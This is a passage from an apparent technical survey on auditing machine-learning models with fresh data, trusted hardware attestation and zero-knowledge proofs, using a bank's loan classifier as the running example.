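- Relaxed soundness: a provider whose model clearly lacks the property on the population almost always fails, even if it cheats.

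Relaxed soundness is the new requirement. It says "clearly" because no finite sample can reliably distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 10.1%. If the limit is t and the margin is δ, the model passes when its measured error is at most t + δ, and a pass is evidence that its true error is at most t + 2δ. For a 10% limit, this gives:

| Fresh samples | Margin δ | Highest measured error that passes | True error that a pass supports | Chance of a wrong verdict, at most |
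|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,600 | 2 points | 12% | 14% or less | 5% |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 12% | 14% or less | 0.07% |
| 40,000 | 1 point | 11% | 12% or less | 0.07% |

To meet the definition, the audit takes three steps in a strict order:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws a random sample from the population and sends it to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes on that sample.

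The provider commits to the model before seeing the audit data and cannot change the model afterwards. Someone who reads the attestation later needs evidence that the commitment came first, such as a timestamp on it from a party other than the provider.

The data must be new to the provider but need not be recent. The bank could use its own confidential records of loans from five years ago, which helps because it takes years to find out whether a borrower repays. The bank would then have to trust that nobody had leaked the records. Couteau and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the auditor collects the data after training.

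The provider sees the sample during the audit, so the auditor needs a new one for the provider's next model. Larger samples also typically require more computation for the proof. If a provider can keep trying, a 5% chance of a wrong verdict is too high. With 14 attempts, each on a fresh sample, a bad model could have a 51% chance of passing at least once. If the chance of a wrong verdict were 0.07% per attempt, the chance of passing at least once would be under 1%.

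Couteau and colleagues reduce how many of the model's answers the auditor has to score. The provider scores the whole sample, and the auditor checks only part of it. To detect a difference of 2 percentage points, the auditor needs roughly 2,500 samples but has to score only about 50, ignoring constant factors. They proved that no such protocol can substantially reduce the number of fresh samples, except when the true rate is close to 0% or 100%. An auditor can use fewer fresh samples if a shared program generates synthetic applicants, but the result then describes those applicants rather than the bank's.

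### Benchmarks in training data

An honest provider can also train a model on the audit data without knowing it. Language models train on text from the web, which includes published benchmarks and their answers. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), such contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports tests of four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The testers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another question from the same benchmark as leaked only if the model wrote out both that question and its reference answer in full, and neither was in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of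 science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

When the testers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway, but it also misses memorized questions that the model did not write out.

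In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues added copies of a mathematics test to the training data of small language models. Up to about ten copies made little difference to scores, but around 100 copies raised them sharply. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorized the answers without learning the mathematics. The largest model had 344 million parameters, and larger ones may learn more from the same exposure.

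An auditor can look for contamination by slightly altering known questions. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of 89 coding tasks, but only 68.0% after changes to their requirements or starting code. Such a drop is weaker evidence of contamination than a reproduced answer, because the altered tasks may be harder.

### Secret audit sets

Audit questions are hard to keep secret when the auditor tests a model through the provider's online service, because the provider receives every question. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that operate computer screens, withholds its private questions unless the provider adequately guarantees not to keep or misuse them, but the auditor still has to trust that guarantee.

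*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) used a TEE instead. Both sides check which software the TEE is running, then send it the model and the questions over encrypted connections, and the auditor receives only overall scores. In a pilot, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark.

Auditors must trust the software inside the TEE and trust the chip maker and the cloud company not to collude. In this pilot, Google supplied both the model and the cloud service, so the auditors' protection depended heavily on the chip makers.

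Outsiders cannot inspect a secret audit set, so they also have to trust whoever assembled it. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) reduces the need for trust by making the data holder disclose a random sample. The holder first commits to every question and registers the list with several independent servers. Seconds later, a public network issues a random number that determines which questions the holder must reveal. The draw is fair if at least one required server is honest and too few members of the network collude to predict the number.

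If each question has a 10% chance of disclosure and 50 are flawed, the sample will include at least one flawed question more than 99% of the time. If only one is flawed, the chance is 10%. Repeated draws would make cheating easier. If ten of 1,000 questions are flawed, a single draw misses all ten about 35% of the time, but a holder that could secretly draw five times and keep the best result would have an 88% chance of getting a sample with no flawed questions. The servers therefore accept only one list under an agreed name. The sample is evidence of the quality of the registered questions, but not of whether they were the right ones to ask.

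### Renewed and reused sets

Some public benchmarks change regularly. LiveBench, a language-model benchmark described in *Position* (2026), replaces about a sixth of its questions every month. A model that finished training just before an update could have seen the five-sixths that remain, so an auditor should count only questions published after the provider committed to the model.

Replacing test questions is also expensive. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a test for AI search agents, is due to be updated only once a year because new facts are scarce and questions cost a lot to generate. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that new questions soon enter training data, and that constantly replacing them makes it hard to track progress over time. The verifier has to trust the publisher to date the questions correctly and not to show them to a provider early.

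*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a sealed exam. Providers freeze their models, and the organizers publish a digest of the encrypted questions. The organizers then test every model with the same software and release everything. The verifier can inspect the questions after the exam, but must trust the organizers to keep them secret until then. If a provider keeps its model on its own servers, the verifier must also trust that the frozen version answered the questions.

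An auditor that cannot get new data can reuse a secret set if it limits what the provider learns. If the auditor reports only "pass" or "fail" and the provider adjusts its model after each verdict, ten verdicts have 1,024 possible combinations, so the provider's strategy can lead to at most 1,024 models. Measuring all of them to within 2 points takes about 13,300 records, compared with 4,600 for a single model, and each further verdict adds about 870. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) uses the same principle, that a short exchange can reveal only a limited amount about the data.

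More detailed feedback needs a larger set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a competition leaderboard that updates a team's score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin. The proof in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) sets that margin at (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n records. With 100 submissions and 4,600 records, the margin is about 14 points, far too coarse to support a claim accurate to 2 points. This is a worst-case figure, and the method worked well on real competition entries.

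For either kind of reuse, the verifier has to trust the auditor to count every attempt and keep the records hidden. Luck and colleagues' protocol shows the records to the provider, so reusing them requires a TEE or another way to compute on hidden data.

### Certified datasets

A third party's certificate can help show that an audit set resembles the bank's applicants, which secrecy does not ensure. For example, a credit bureau could certify that a file is a random sample of loan applications from a stated place and year. The bank would then have to trust the bureau's records and sampling.

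Some methods depend on such a certificate. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) prove the value of a statistic that is computed from a model and its training data and tends to predict how well the model will do on new data. They assume the training data are authentic, and their method offers no protection if the provider forged them. Luck and colleagues suggest each person could sign their own record, which would make forgery harder, but they leave an efficient version to future work.

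A certificate for a public dataset does not protect the bank from a provider that trained on that dataset, so the credit bureau would also have to keep its file secret until the provider had committed to a model.

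## Running the measurement inside trusted hardware

A fresh audit set protects the bank only if someone actually runs the model on it. The provider usually wants to run the measurement itself to avoid handing over the model. A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets it do so without requiring the bank to trust the provider's word about the result.

### One attestation, step by step

Suppose the provider has committed to the loan classifier, the auditor has sent a new file of applications, and the bank wants to know the demographic parity gap. The provider's server has Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which can set aside a region of memory, called an enclave, that the operating system can neither read nor change. The measurement takes six steps:

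1. The server loads the measuring program into an enclave. The processor computes a digest of the enclave's initial contents, which covers the program and the software libraries it uses.
2. The program reads the model and the audit set into the enclave, computing a digest of each file as it reads.
3. It runs the model on the audit set and calculates the gap.
4. It writes a short record containing both digests and the gap, and passes a digest of this record to the processor.
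5. The trusted hardware puts the record's digest and the enclave's digest into one report and signs it with a key that other software cannot reach.
6. The bank checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, checks that the record matches its digest, and looks up the enclave's digest in a list of programs it accepts.

The program must compute each digest from the copy it then uses. The provider controls the disk, so if the program computed the digest and then reopened the file to run the model, the provider could swap the file in between. The report would then contain the loan classifier's digest but the gap measured on a fairer model.

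Duddu and colleagues built Laminator around these steps. Its verifier software lists the properties each measuring program is approved to measure, so the bank would reject a fairness figure from a program approved only for accuracy. The bank need not examine every program itself, because a trusted party can certify that a program with a given digest measures a given property. Unlike the certifier in the 2004 proposals for ordinary computers, the trusted party examines a program that can then measure thousands of new models.

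A provider could also send an old report in answer to a new request. To prevent this, the bank can send a random number that the program must include in the data the hardware signs. A random number doesn't work for a record that many verifiers will read later, so Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a timestamp instead.

The signature shows which program ran, but the program may contain mistakes. As Duddu and colleagues point out, attesting that a provider trained a model with a privacy-protecting method does not show that the provider implemented the method correctly.

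### Laminator's attestations

Laminator produces six kinds of attestation, each of which ties several things together under one signature:

| Attestation | What the signed report links |
|---|---|
| Data distribution | The training set's digest and a statistic, such as the proportion of women |
| Training | The digests of the training set, the network's design, the training settings and the finished model |
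| Accuracy | The digests of the model and test set, and the accuracy |
| Fairness | The digests of the model and test set, and a fairness metric such as the demographic parity gap |
| Robustness | The digests of the model and a set of adversarial examples, and the model's accuracy on them |
| Inference | The digests of the model, one input and the model's output |

The bank can chain attestations by matching digests. If the training report, the fairness report and the report on one applicant's decision all contain the same model digest, the bank can conclude that the decision came from a model trained on the reported dataset and measured to have the reported fairness gap.

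For the robustness attestation, one program alters the test inputs within a stated distance to try to fool the model, and another measures the model's accuracy on the altered inputs. The result is robust accuracy against one attack, not a certified radius. The bank should find out which attack was used and check that it targeted the model being attested, because examples made to fool a different model usually reduce accuracy less.

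Laminator can attest any property that a Python program can measure, so a provider could run a certification tool inside the enclave instead of an attack test and have the certified accuracy signed. The measuring program could also draw its own random seed to stop the provider from choosing a favourable one, but the provider could still repeat the whole run and discard results it disliked.

A training attestation is a hardware-based proof of training, so it rules out a backdoor planted through the random numbers only if it covers those numbers too. The bank and provider could include their agreed seed in the training settings, whose digest the hardware signs. The certifier would also need to check that the training program takes all its random numbers from that seed.

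### What Laminator costs

Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator on three tasks: predicting from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000, judging from a photograph whether a person is under 30, and judging whether a film review is positive. They trained a small and a large model for each task, with 12,000 to 14.7 million parameters.

| Operation | Time added by attestation |
|---|---|
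| Data distribution (census and faces) | 0.36% to 2.05% |
| Training | At most 0.32% |
| Accuracy | At most 0.35% |
| One inference, with its own hardware report | 40% to 3,955% |
| One inference, signed with a key created in the enclave | 17% to 117% |

Producing a hardware report took about 17 to 32 milliseconds regardless of model size, and most of the remaining overhead came from computing digests. This overhead is trivial next to hours of training. But the smallest census model takes only 0.75 milliseconds to load and answer, so producing a separate report for each answer makes it take about 40 times as long. The enclave can instead create a signing key when it starts, obtain one hardware report for that key, and sign each answer in software with the key.

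These percentages compare Laminator with the same work inside an enclave without attestation, so they leave out the overhead of the enclave itself. Training the larger review model took 59 hours on an ordinary processor. The tests did not time fairness or robustness measurements separately. Measuring fairness should take about as long as measuring accuracy, because the program makes the same predictions, but measuring robustness involves the extra work of generating adversarial examples.

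### Large models and data outside the enclave

Laminator needs the whole computation to stay inside one enclave, which is impractical for large language models. These models need graphics processors (GPUs), and their training data can exceed 800 gigabytes, too much to keep in protected memory.

PAL\*M, Chantasantitam and colleagues' system for generative models, uses Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protect a whole virtual machine instead of one program. The virtual machine exchanges data with an NVIDIA H100 GPU over an encrypted channel. The GPU can attest to its own firmware and settings, and the final report includes this evidence.

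The dataset stays on a disk that the provider controls, and the program fetches records as it needs them. PAL\*M hashes each record when it arrives in protected memory, because the provider could change records after a digest computed at the start. But training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running digest depends on the order.

PAL\*M solves this with an incremental multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order. A function h turns each record into a number, and the program multiplies these numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime q:

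digest = h(record 1) × h(record 2) × … × h(record n) mod q

Suppose q is 11 and three records become 3, 5 and 7. Their product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11, and the order in which the program reads the records doesn't matter. If the provider replaces the second record with one that becomes 4, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7. With such a small prime, a forger could easily find other records that also give 6. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime, which should make finding a matching set infeasible.

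The provider could still swap records without changing the product, for example by supplying record 9 when the program requests record 2 and vice versa. This matters because the order of the training data can shift a model's fairness gap, as Ganesh and colleagues found. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record together with the position the program requested, so any swap changes the digest.

The method works only if the program reads the whole dataset. For partial reads, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a tree of digests, which takes more work per record. If a trusted party has already certified the dataset under an ordinary digest, PAL\*M can produce a separate attestation that the ordinary digest and the multiset hash came from the same data.

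### PAL\*M's overheads and formal proof

Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and fine-tuned and tested three larger models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Phi-4-Mini. The table shows PAL\*M's share of total running time, compared with the same work on the same protected machine without PAL\*M.

| Operation | Data in protected memory | Data read from disk |
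|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1% to 0.2% | 1.4% to 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice benchmark (MMLU) | 0.9% to 2.5% | 7.7% to 11.2% |
| Translation benchmark | 0.1% to 0.4% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Dataset statistics | 0.02% | 42.5% |
| Quantizing Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% (no dataset) | – |
| Chat session of 50 prompts | 3.8% to 11.4% | – |
| Single-prompt test | 46% to 66% | – |

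The paper's summary gives an overhead below 11% for common operations, which is about right, though two measurements slightly exceed it. The figures for data read from disk vary so much because the multiset hash takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, whatever the program does with it. Fine-tuning Llama takes 311 milliseconds per record, so the hash adds little time. Computing dataset statistics takes under 4 milliseconds per record, so the hash raised the total time from 332 to 577 minutes. The provider can reuse those statistics whenever it uses the dataset again.

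In the single-prompt test, computing the digest of the model takes up most of the extra time. For Llama, whose files take up 15 gigabytes, this added 27 seconds to work that otherwise took about 15 seconds. A chat session spreads this time over many replies. Because the report includes a digest of the whole conversation, a chat session also makes it harder for a provider to ask the same question repeatedly and attest only the best answer.

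The team used Tamarin, a program that searches for flaws in security protocols, to check PAL\*M's message exchange against a modeled attacker who controls the host machine and the network. Tamarin confirmed that this attacker cannot get the verifier to accept a forged report or a report from a different software configuration, and cannot learn the secret keys or confidential outputs.

The proof assumes that Intel's hardware works as described. It also treats the virtual machine and GPU as a single trusted unit, so it does not cover an attacker who reassigns the GPU. The proof covers only the protocol, so the Python code that reads the data and calculates the metrics could still contain a mistake.

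### Audits between parties that distrust each other

An auditor that wants to reuse its questions can send them to a TEE instead of to the provider, as in the pilot by Trask and colleagues. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use the same approach and also cover quantized models and individual replies. The design has three protocols:

- **Preparation.** The TEE creates an encryption key and proves that the key belongs to an approved program. The provider encrypts its model with that key and sends it in. The program quantizes the model and signs the digests of both versions.
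- **Audit.** The provider sends the quantized model, and the auditor sends its test program and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the test or the model cannot alter the digests, and releases only an overall score. It publishes the attestation in a public log.
- **Inference.** A new TEE loads the model and stops if its digest does not match the audited one. It signs each reply together with the prompt, the model's digest and the audit score.

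The attested quantization shows that the smaller model came from the larger one but not that the two behave alike, so an audit of the smaller model is only indirect evidence about the original. The published pseudocode for the audit lists the digests of the model and the test as signed fields but leaves out the score. A working system must sign the score too, or whoever runs the host could publish a different one with a genuine attestation.

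The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which offered no GPU, so Schnabl and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.1 8B quantized to four bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic replies.

| | In the enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
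| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much per token (a word or part of a word) as the same number of ordinary processor cores, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor outside an enclave with the GPU. The paper predicts that the overhead will fall to about five times with GPUs that support TEEs.

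With 500 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the three quantized runs do not differ meaningfully. The GPU version did better, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to its higher precision and different limits on prompt length. The toxicity result is even less certain in relative terms, since 12 toxic replies out of 500 are compatible with a true rate from about 1.4% to 4.1%. A hardware signature does not narrow that range, so a regulator with a 3% limit could not treat the attested 2.4% as a clear pass.

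### When the program changes after the report

The signed report covers the TEE's starting contents and the files that the measuring program reads, but not what happens in memory afterwards.

Suppose the provider runs two loan classifiers in one protected virtual machine, the audited one and a faster one it never submitted for audit. An attacker could exploit a bug in a machine-learning library to redirect loan applications to the faster model, or to overwrite a result just before the program records the result's digest. The virtual machine's report would still look correct because the machine started with the expected software.

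The starting digest can also omit some start-up data. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes earlier research in which a malicious host used such data to insert code into a protected virtual machine.

*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents EVOLVE, a system that records whether the requested operation produced the output. This record is called a proof of execution. Before deployment, a modified compiler rewrites the machine-learning software so that a small monitor checks almost every write to memory. The monitor also checks every indirect call, where the program determines which code to run next only while it is running.

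Each model has its own region of memory. When the bank requests a decision from the audited classifier, the monitor allows only code from that classifier's region, and any shared library it is using, to write to the output area. If code from the other classifier tries to write there, the monitor blocks it and records a violation.

The monitor keeps four flags, which show whether the operation started, whether it finished, whether all writes were allowed and whether all indirect calls were allowed. The hardware signs the flags together with the input and output, and the bank accepts the result only if all four flags are 1. The monitor's basic checking functions have machine-checked proofs of correctness, but the monitor as a whole does not.

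The listed violations cover forbidden calls and writes to the input, the output and the monitor's own data, but not changes to a model's weights. EVOLVE can show that the audited classifier's code produced the output, but the provider also needs to keep the weights in read-only memory or check them again before use.

EVOLVE made each request take 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. The worst case took 3.73 times as long, but the largest increase was under 2 milliseconds. Checking each write takes about half a microsecond, so the overhead is highest for models that do little calculation between writes.

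This is acceptable for a loan classifier, but EVOLVE does not yet work with large language models. It runs software directly on the virtual machine's firmware, without the operating system kernel that NVIDIA's GPU drivers need. The monitor also cannot observe what a GPU writes to its own memory. For now, a provider can use PAL\*M to attest a large model on a GPU or EVOLVE to check a small model's execution, but no prototype does both.

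### What the bank has to trust

A bank that relies on a hardware attestation trusts the chip maker to design the TEE correctly, keep its root keys secret and issue certificates only to genuine chips. With PAL\*M, the bank has to trust both Intel and NVIDIA in this way. With the Attestable Audits prototype, Amazon supplies both the protected hardware and the cloud service.

The bank also trusts the measuring program, or the person who certified it. A matching digest is useful only if someone has examined the code and knows, for example, that it counts applicants who left the gender question blank. The certifier must keep the list of accepted programs up to date and remove any found to have bugs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) likewise states that the strength of hardware evidence depends on the TEE's implementation, up-to-date reference values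 and trust in the vendor.

The designs also depend on nobody extracting keys through a physical attack or a side channel, an indirect clue such as timing or power use. PAL\*M and EVOLVE explicitly treat both kinds of attack as out of scope. Duddu and colleagues leave it to the chip maker to protect Laminator's signing keys. Schnabl and colleagues do consider physical attackers, but rely on memory encryption to stop them.

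Excluding physical attacks makes more sense for ordinary cloud computing than for property attestation. A cloud customer mainly worries about malicious software on the host, and a large cloud company has little reason to attack its own servers. But a model provider that owns the server has unlimited physical access to it and a motive to forge a good result. The bank could therefore require the measurement to run in a data centre the provider does not control. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure verifiers that a protected virtual machine is running in a data centre. The bank would then have to trust the data centre's operator not to collude with the provider.

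### Stolen attestation keys

In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported an attack called TEE.fail. Researchers with physical access to a server inspected the traffic between its processor and memory and extracted cryptographic keys from Intel and AMD systems. In some cases these included secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. The researchers then showed that someone with these keys could defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation and run AI software without any TEE protection. The attack directly affects designs such as PAL\*M, which combines an Intel TEE with an NVIDIA GPU.

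Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, appeared a few weeks before TEE.fail but worked only on an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD published advisories in response to TEE.fail. Shen and Qin note that the standard security model for these chips generally excludes attacks that require physical access, though AMD has added protections against some attacks on memory.

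Shen and Qin's own attack needs only software. It affects EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, the company's current TEE design. AMD derives each chip's signing key from a secret root value and the chip's firmware version. The calculation is one-way, so someone who breaks into old firmware should not be able to work out the key for a newer version. A report signed with the newest key should therefore prove that the firmware is up to date.

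Someone who controls a Milan server can recover the root value itself and forge a report for any firmware version, so a bank that accepted only reports from updated chips would still accept the forgery. Shen and Qin reported the attack to AMD in two parts, in January and April 2026, and AMD published a security bulletin on the first part. Most of the repairs Shen and Qin propose would change the chip's hardware or its permanent start-up code, which would help future chips more than those already in use. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan.

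A dishonest provider with the key from just one genuine chip can sign a false report that an approved program measured the loan classifier and found no gap, without running the program. If the bank accepts reports from any genuine chip of that type, the forged report will pass every check. Accepting reports only from chips that a known data centre has registered would make forgery harder.

When someone discovers that a key or a generation of chips is vulnerable, the bank can no longer distinguish genuine records already signed with that key or those chips from forgeries, because both have mathematically valid signatures. An independent timestamp can show that a record existed before researchers published an attack, but someone else may have discovered the flaw earlier. The Milan flaws were present when AMD made the chips, so a record from 2024 could have been forged even though Shen and Qin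 did not publish until 2026.

The best remedy is usually to repeat the measurement on unaffected hardware. For a fairness or accuracy claim, this is practical if the provider has kept the model and measuring program and the auditor has kept the audit set. The bank can use the digests in the old record to confirm that these are the same files. The audit set can be reused if independent evidence shows that the provider committed to the model before seeing the set.

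A training attestation is much harder to replace, because the provider would have to train the model again. Retraining could take weeks, and small differences in hardware and arithmetic might produce different weights. If the new weights have a different digest, the new attestation does not cover the old model.

A stolen key can also expose confidential files. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the provider and auditor check an attestation before sending their files, so an attacker who forged one could trick them into sending a confidential model or test encrypted in a form the attacker can read. Repeating the audit would not undo the leak.

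Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each audit separately on several vendors' hardware, so that verifiers can decide later which attestation to trust. A bank that requires all the attestations to agree would be fooled only if someone had broken every system. But each additional system receives a copy of the model and the questions, and a flaw in any one system could leak both.

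## Proving the measurement with cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof lets the bank check a measurement without trusting the chip that ran it. The provider runs the loan classifier on any computer, keeps the weights secret, and sends a proof that the result is correct. A provider that extracted a signing key from its server could forge a hardware report, but the key would not help it forge a proof. Generating a proof is slow because it takes far more computation than the measurement itself.

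### Turning a fairness gap into equations

The proof systems in this section work with additions and multiplications of whole numbers. The provider therefore has to rewrite the measurement as a long list of equations, called constraints. For the loan classifier's demographic parity gap, this takes five steps:

1. The provider commits to the model's weights.
2. A compiler converts the model into constraints, for example that a neuron's output equals a particular sum of products.
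3. The provider runs the model on every audit record and keeps the intermediate values.
4. Further constraints count the approvals in each group and compare the gap with the limit.
5. The provider proves that it knows weights and intermediate values that match the commitment and satisfy every constraint. The bank checks the proof against the commitment.

Division is awkward with whole numbers, so step 4 multiplies the fractions out. In the fairness example, the model approved 960 of 1,600 men and 208 of 400 women, and the limit was 10 points. Instead of checking that 960/1,600 − 208/400 is at most 0.10, the constraints check that

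960 × 400 − 208 × 1,600 ≤ 0.10 × 1,600 × 400

The left side is 51,200 and the right side is 64,000, so the provider can prove that the gap is within the limit. But the 95% interval for that gap ran from 2.5 to 13.5 points, so the fairness claim remains unresolved even with a valid proof. The bank could ask the provider to reveal the four counts, from which anyone can calculate the interval, or to add a constraint that the top of the interval is below the limit.

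### Rounding

Weights and scores are fractions, so the provider multiplies each one by a fixed scale and rounds it to a whole number. With a scale of 256, 0.3 becomes 77 and 0.5 becomes 128. Their product, 9,856, has been scaled twice, so the provider divides it by 256, keeps 38 and drops the remainder of 128. The result, 38/256, is about 0.148 instead of 0.15.

The provider also has to prove that it rounded correctly. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses one constraint to check that 38 × 256 + 128 = 9,856, and a lookup table to check that the remainder is between 0 and 255. Without the table, the provider could claim a result of 10 with a remainder of 7,296, which satisfies the same equation. Lookup tables also handle functions that are hard to express with additions and multiplications, such as a ReLU neuron's test for negative numbers.

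Practical systems usually use finer scales, but a finer scale can make the proof require more computation. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) found in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that outputs could shift by a few percent when they gave up accuracy to save resources. Such a shift changes a decision only if the applicant's score is near the cut-off. If rounding turns refusals into approvals for four of the 400 women, the women's approval rate rises by 1 percentage point. In general, the gap in approval rates can move by at most the share of men whose decisions change plus the share of women whose decisions change.

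The provider can count these changes before generating any proofs, and should report them. The proof covers only the rounded model. If applicants get decisions from the original model, the bank also needs to know how often the two models' decisions differ.

### One proof for every audit record

South and colleagues' system accepts models in ONNX, a common file format, and generates a separate proof for each answer. The last column of the table shows how long it takes to prove 4,600 answers one after another. As explained in the earlier discussion of audit data, a 2-point margin requires roughly that many fresh records.

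| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one answer | Proving key | Time for 4,600 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fully connected network | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 14 MB | 23 minutes |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 390 MB | 4 hours |
| LSTM (an older type of sequence model) | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 4.1 GB | 45 hours |
| Image generator | 1.07 million | 142 seconds | 16 GB | 7.6 days |
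| Small transformer | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 219 GB | 148 days |

The transformer has about a quarter as many parameters as the image generator but takes 20 times as long, because the time depends on the number of operations and not directly on the number of parameters. The proving key, a file the provider needs to generate proofs, has to fit in memory, so it often limits the size of the model. The bank does little of the work, since checking one of the transformer's proofs takes 2.7 seconds.

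Each token a language model generates also needs its own proof. At 2,781 seconds per proof, proving a 100-token reply one token at a time would take 77 hours, although the provider can generate the full reply first and then prove the tokens in parallel.

The provider has to decide how much to publish. If it releases all the individual proofs, the bank can see every answer and calculate other metrics, including gaps the provider never mentioned. But a competitor could use the answers to train an imitation of the model. The provider can instead combine the proofs into one that reveals only the final accuracy, which protects the model but could hide a large difference in its results for men and women.

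Live decisions need proofs too, since the provider could pass the audit with one model and use another. South and colleagues suggest giving the applicant an answer immediately and proving it later, either every time or when someone challenges it. A late proof shows that the committed model can produce that answer, but not that it did so at the time, since another model might have given the same answer. Random challenges over many applications make a substitution much harder to hide.

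### A certificate for one applicant

An average over an audit set gives little information about any particular applicant. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) proves local individual fairness around one person's input. The certificate is the ℓ2 radius around that input within which the applicant's sex should make no difference to the decision.

A network of ReLU neurons divides all possible applications into regions, and within each region the score is a weighted sum of the fields. For each possible value of sex, FairProof starts in the applicant's region and searches outwards, crossing the nearest boundaries first, until it reaches one where the decision changes. The certificate is the smallest of the distances from the applicant to these decision-changing boundaries.

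Calculating the exact distance to a wall is difficult because the wall has edges. FairProof calculates the distance to the infinite plane that contains the wall, which takes only simple arithmetic. This distance is never longer than the exact one, so the shortcut can only make the radius smaller.

The bank should confirm that the proof also compares the decisions themselves. If a model firmly approves a man and firmly refuses an otherwise identical woman, both applicants are far from the point where its decision would change, so comparing only those distances would make the model look fair.

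On a set of German loan applications, generating a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average, and each was only 43.5 KB. But the largest network had two hidden layers, with eight and two neurons, which Zhang and colleagues count as 130 parameters. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the provider has to find a point in every region beforehand. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be impractical for very large models.

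FairProof's central calculation is a robustness certificate. If the bank treats no field as sensitive, the radius is an ordinary certified radius, so the same method could prove robustness claims for equally small networks. Proving a randomized smoothing certificate directly would be much slower, taking more than eight hours for a single application with 100,000 noisy copies and 0.3 seconds per proof.

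### Checking decisions after customers receive them

Even a one-minute proof is too slow for many online services. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, moved the expensive work to a later audit. Their system has three phases:

- **Certification.** The provider commits to a model and a calibration dataset, and proves that the gap on that dataset is below the limit. It can set a different approval cut-off for each group to achieve this.
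- **Answering.** The applicant and the provider exchange signed copies of the application and decision. The applicant sends the auditor a digest of both, which reveals neither. This takes about a quarter of a second.
- **Audit.** The provider commits to all the applications and decisions and proves that the gap among them is below the limit. For a random sample, it also proves that the committed model made the decision and that the record matches the applicant's digest.

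The sample can be small because a provider has to falsify many records to change the gap. To shift it by ε, the provider must falsify at least a share ε/2 of the records in one of the two groups. If the auditor checks ν random records from each group, the chance of catching the provider is at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

Franzese and colleagues recommend checking 7,600 records, or 3,800 per group. A provider that shifted the gap by 1 point would then have about a 1 in 190 million chance of escaping detection. For a shift of a quarter of a point, the chance would be 0.9%. The paper also gives the 1-in-190-million figure for 1,000 checks per group, but its formula gives 0.7%.

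The required sample doesn't grow with the number of customers. For logistic regression, which scores applicants with a single weighted sum, an audit with 7,600 checks took about 5,000 seconds on a laptop, most of it spent matching records to digests. Franzese and colleagues did not run the audit for an image classifier with 42.5 million parameters and a million customers, but they estimate it would take about 115 days of computing, compared with 17 years if the provider proved every answer.

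OATH measures fairness on the people who used the service, so the provider gains little by choosing an easy calibration dataset. But it finds unfair decisions only after customers have received them. It also assumes that nobody can create fake customers, which a provider could use to narrow the measured gap between groups. A model with separate cut-offs for men and women could fail FairProof's test.

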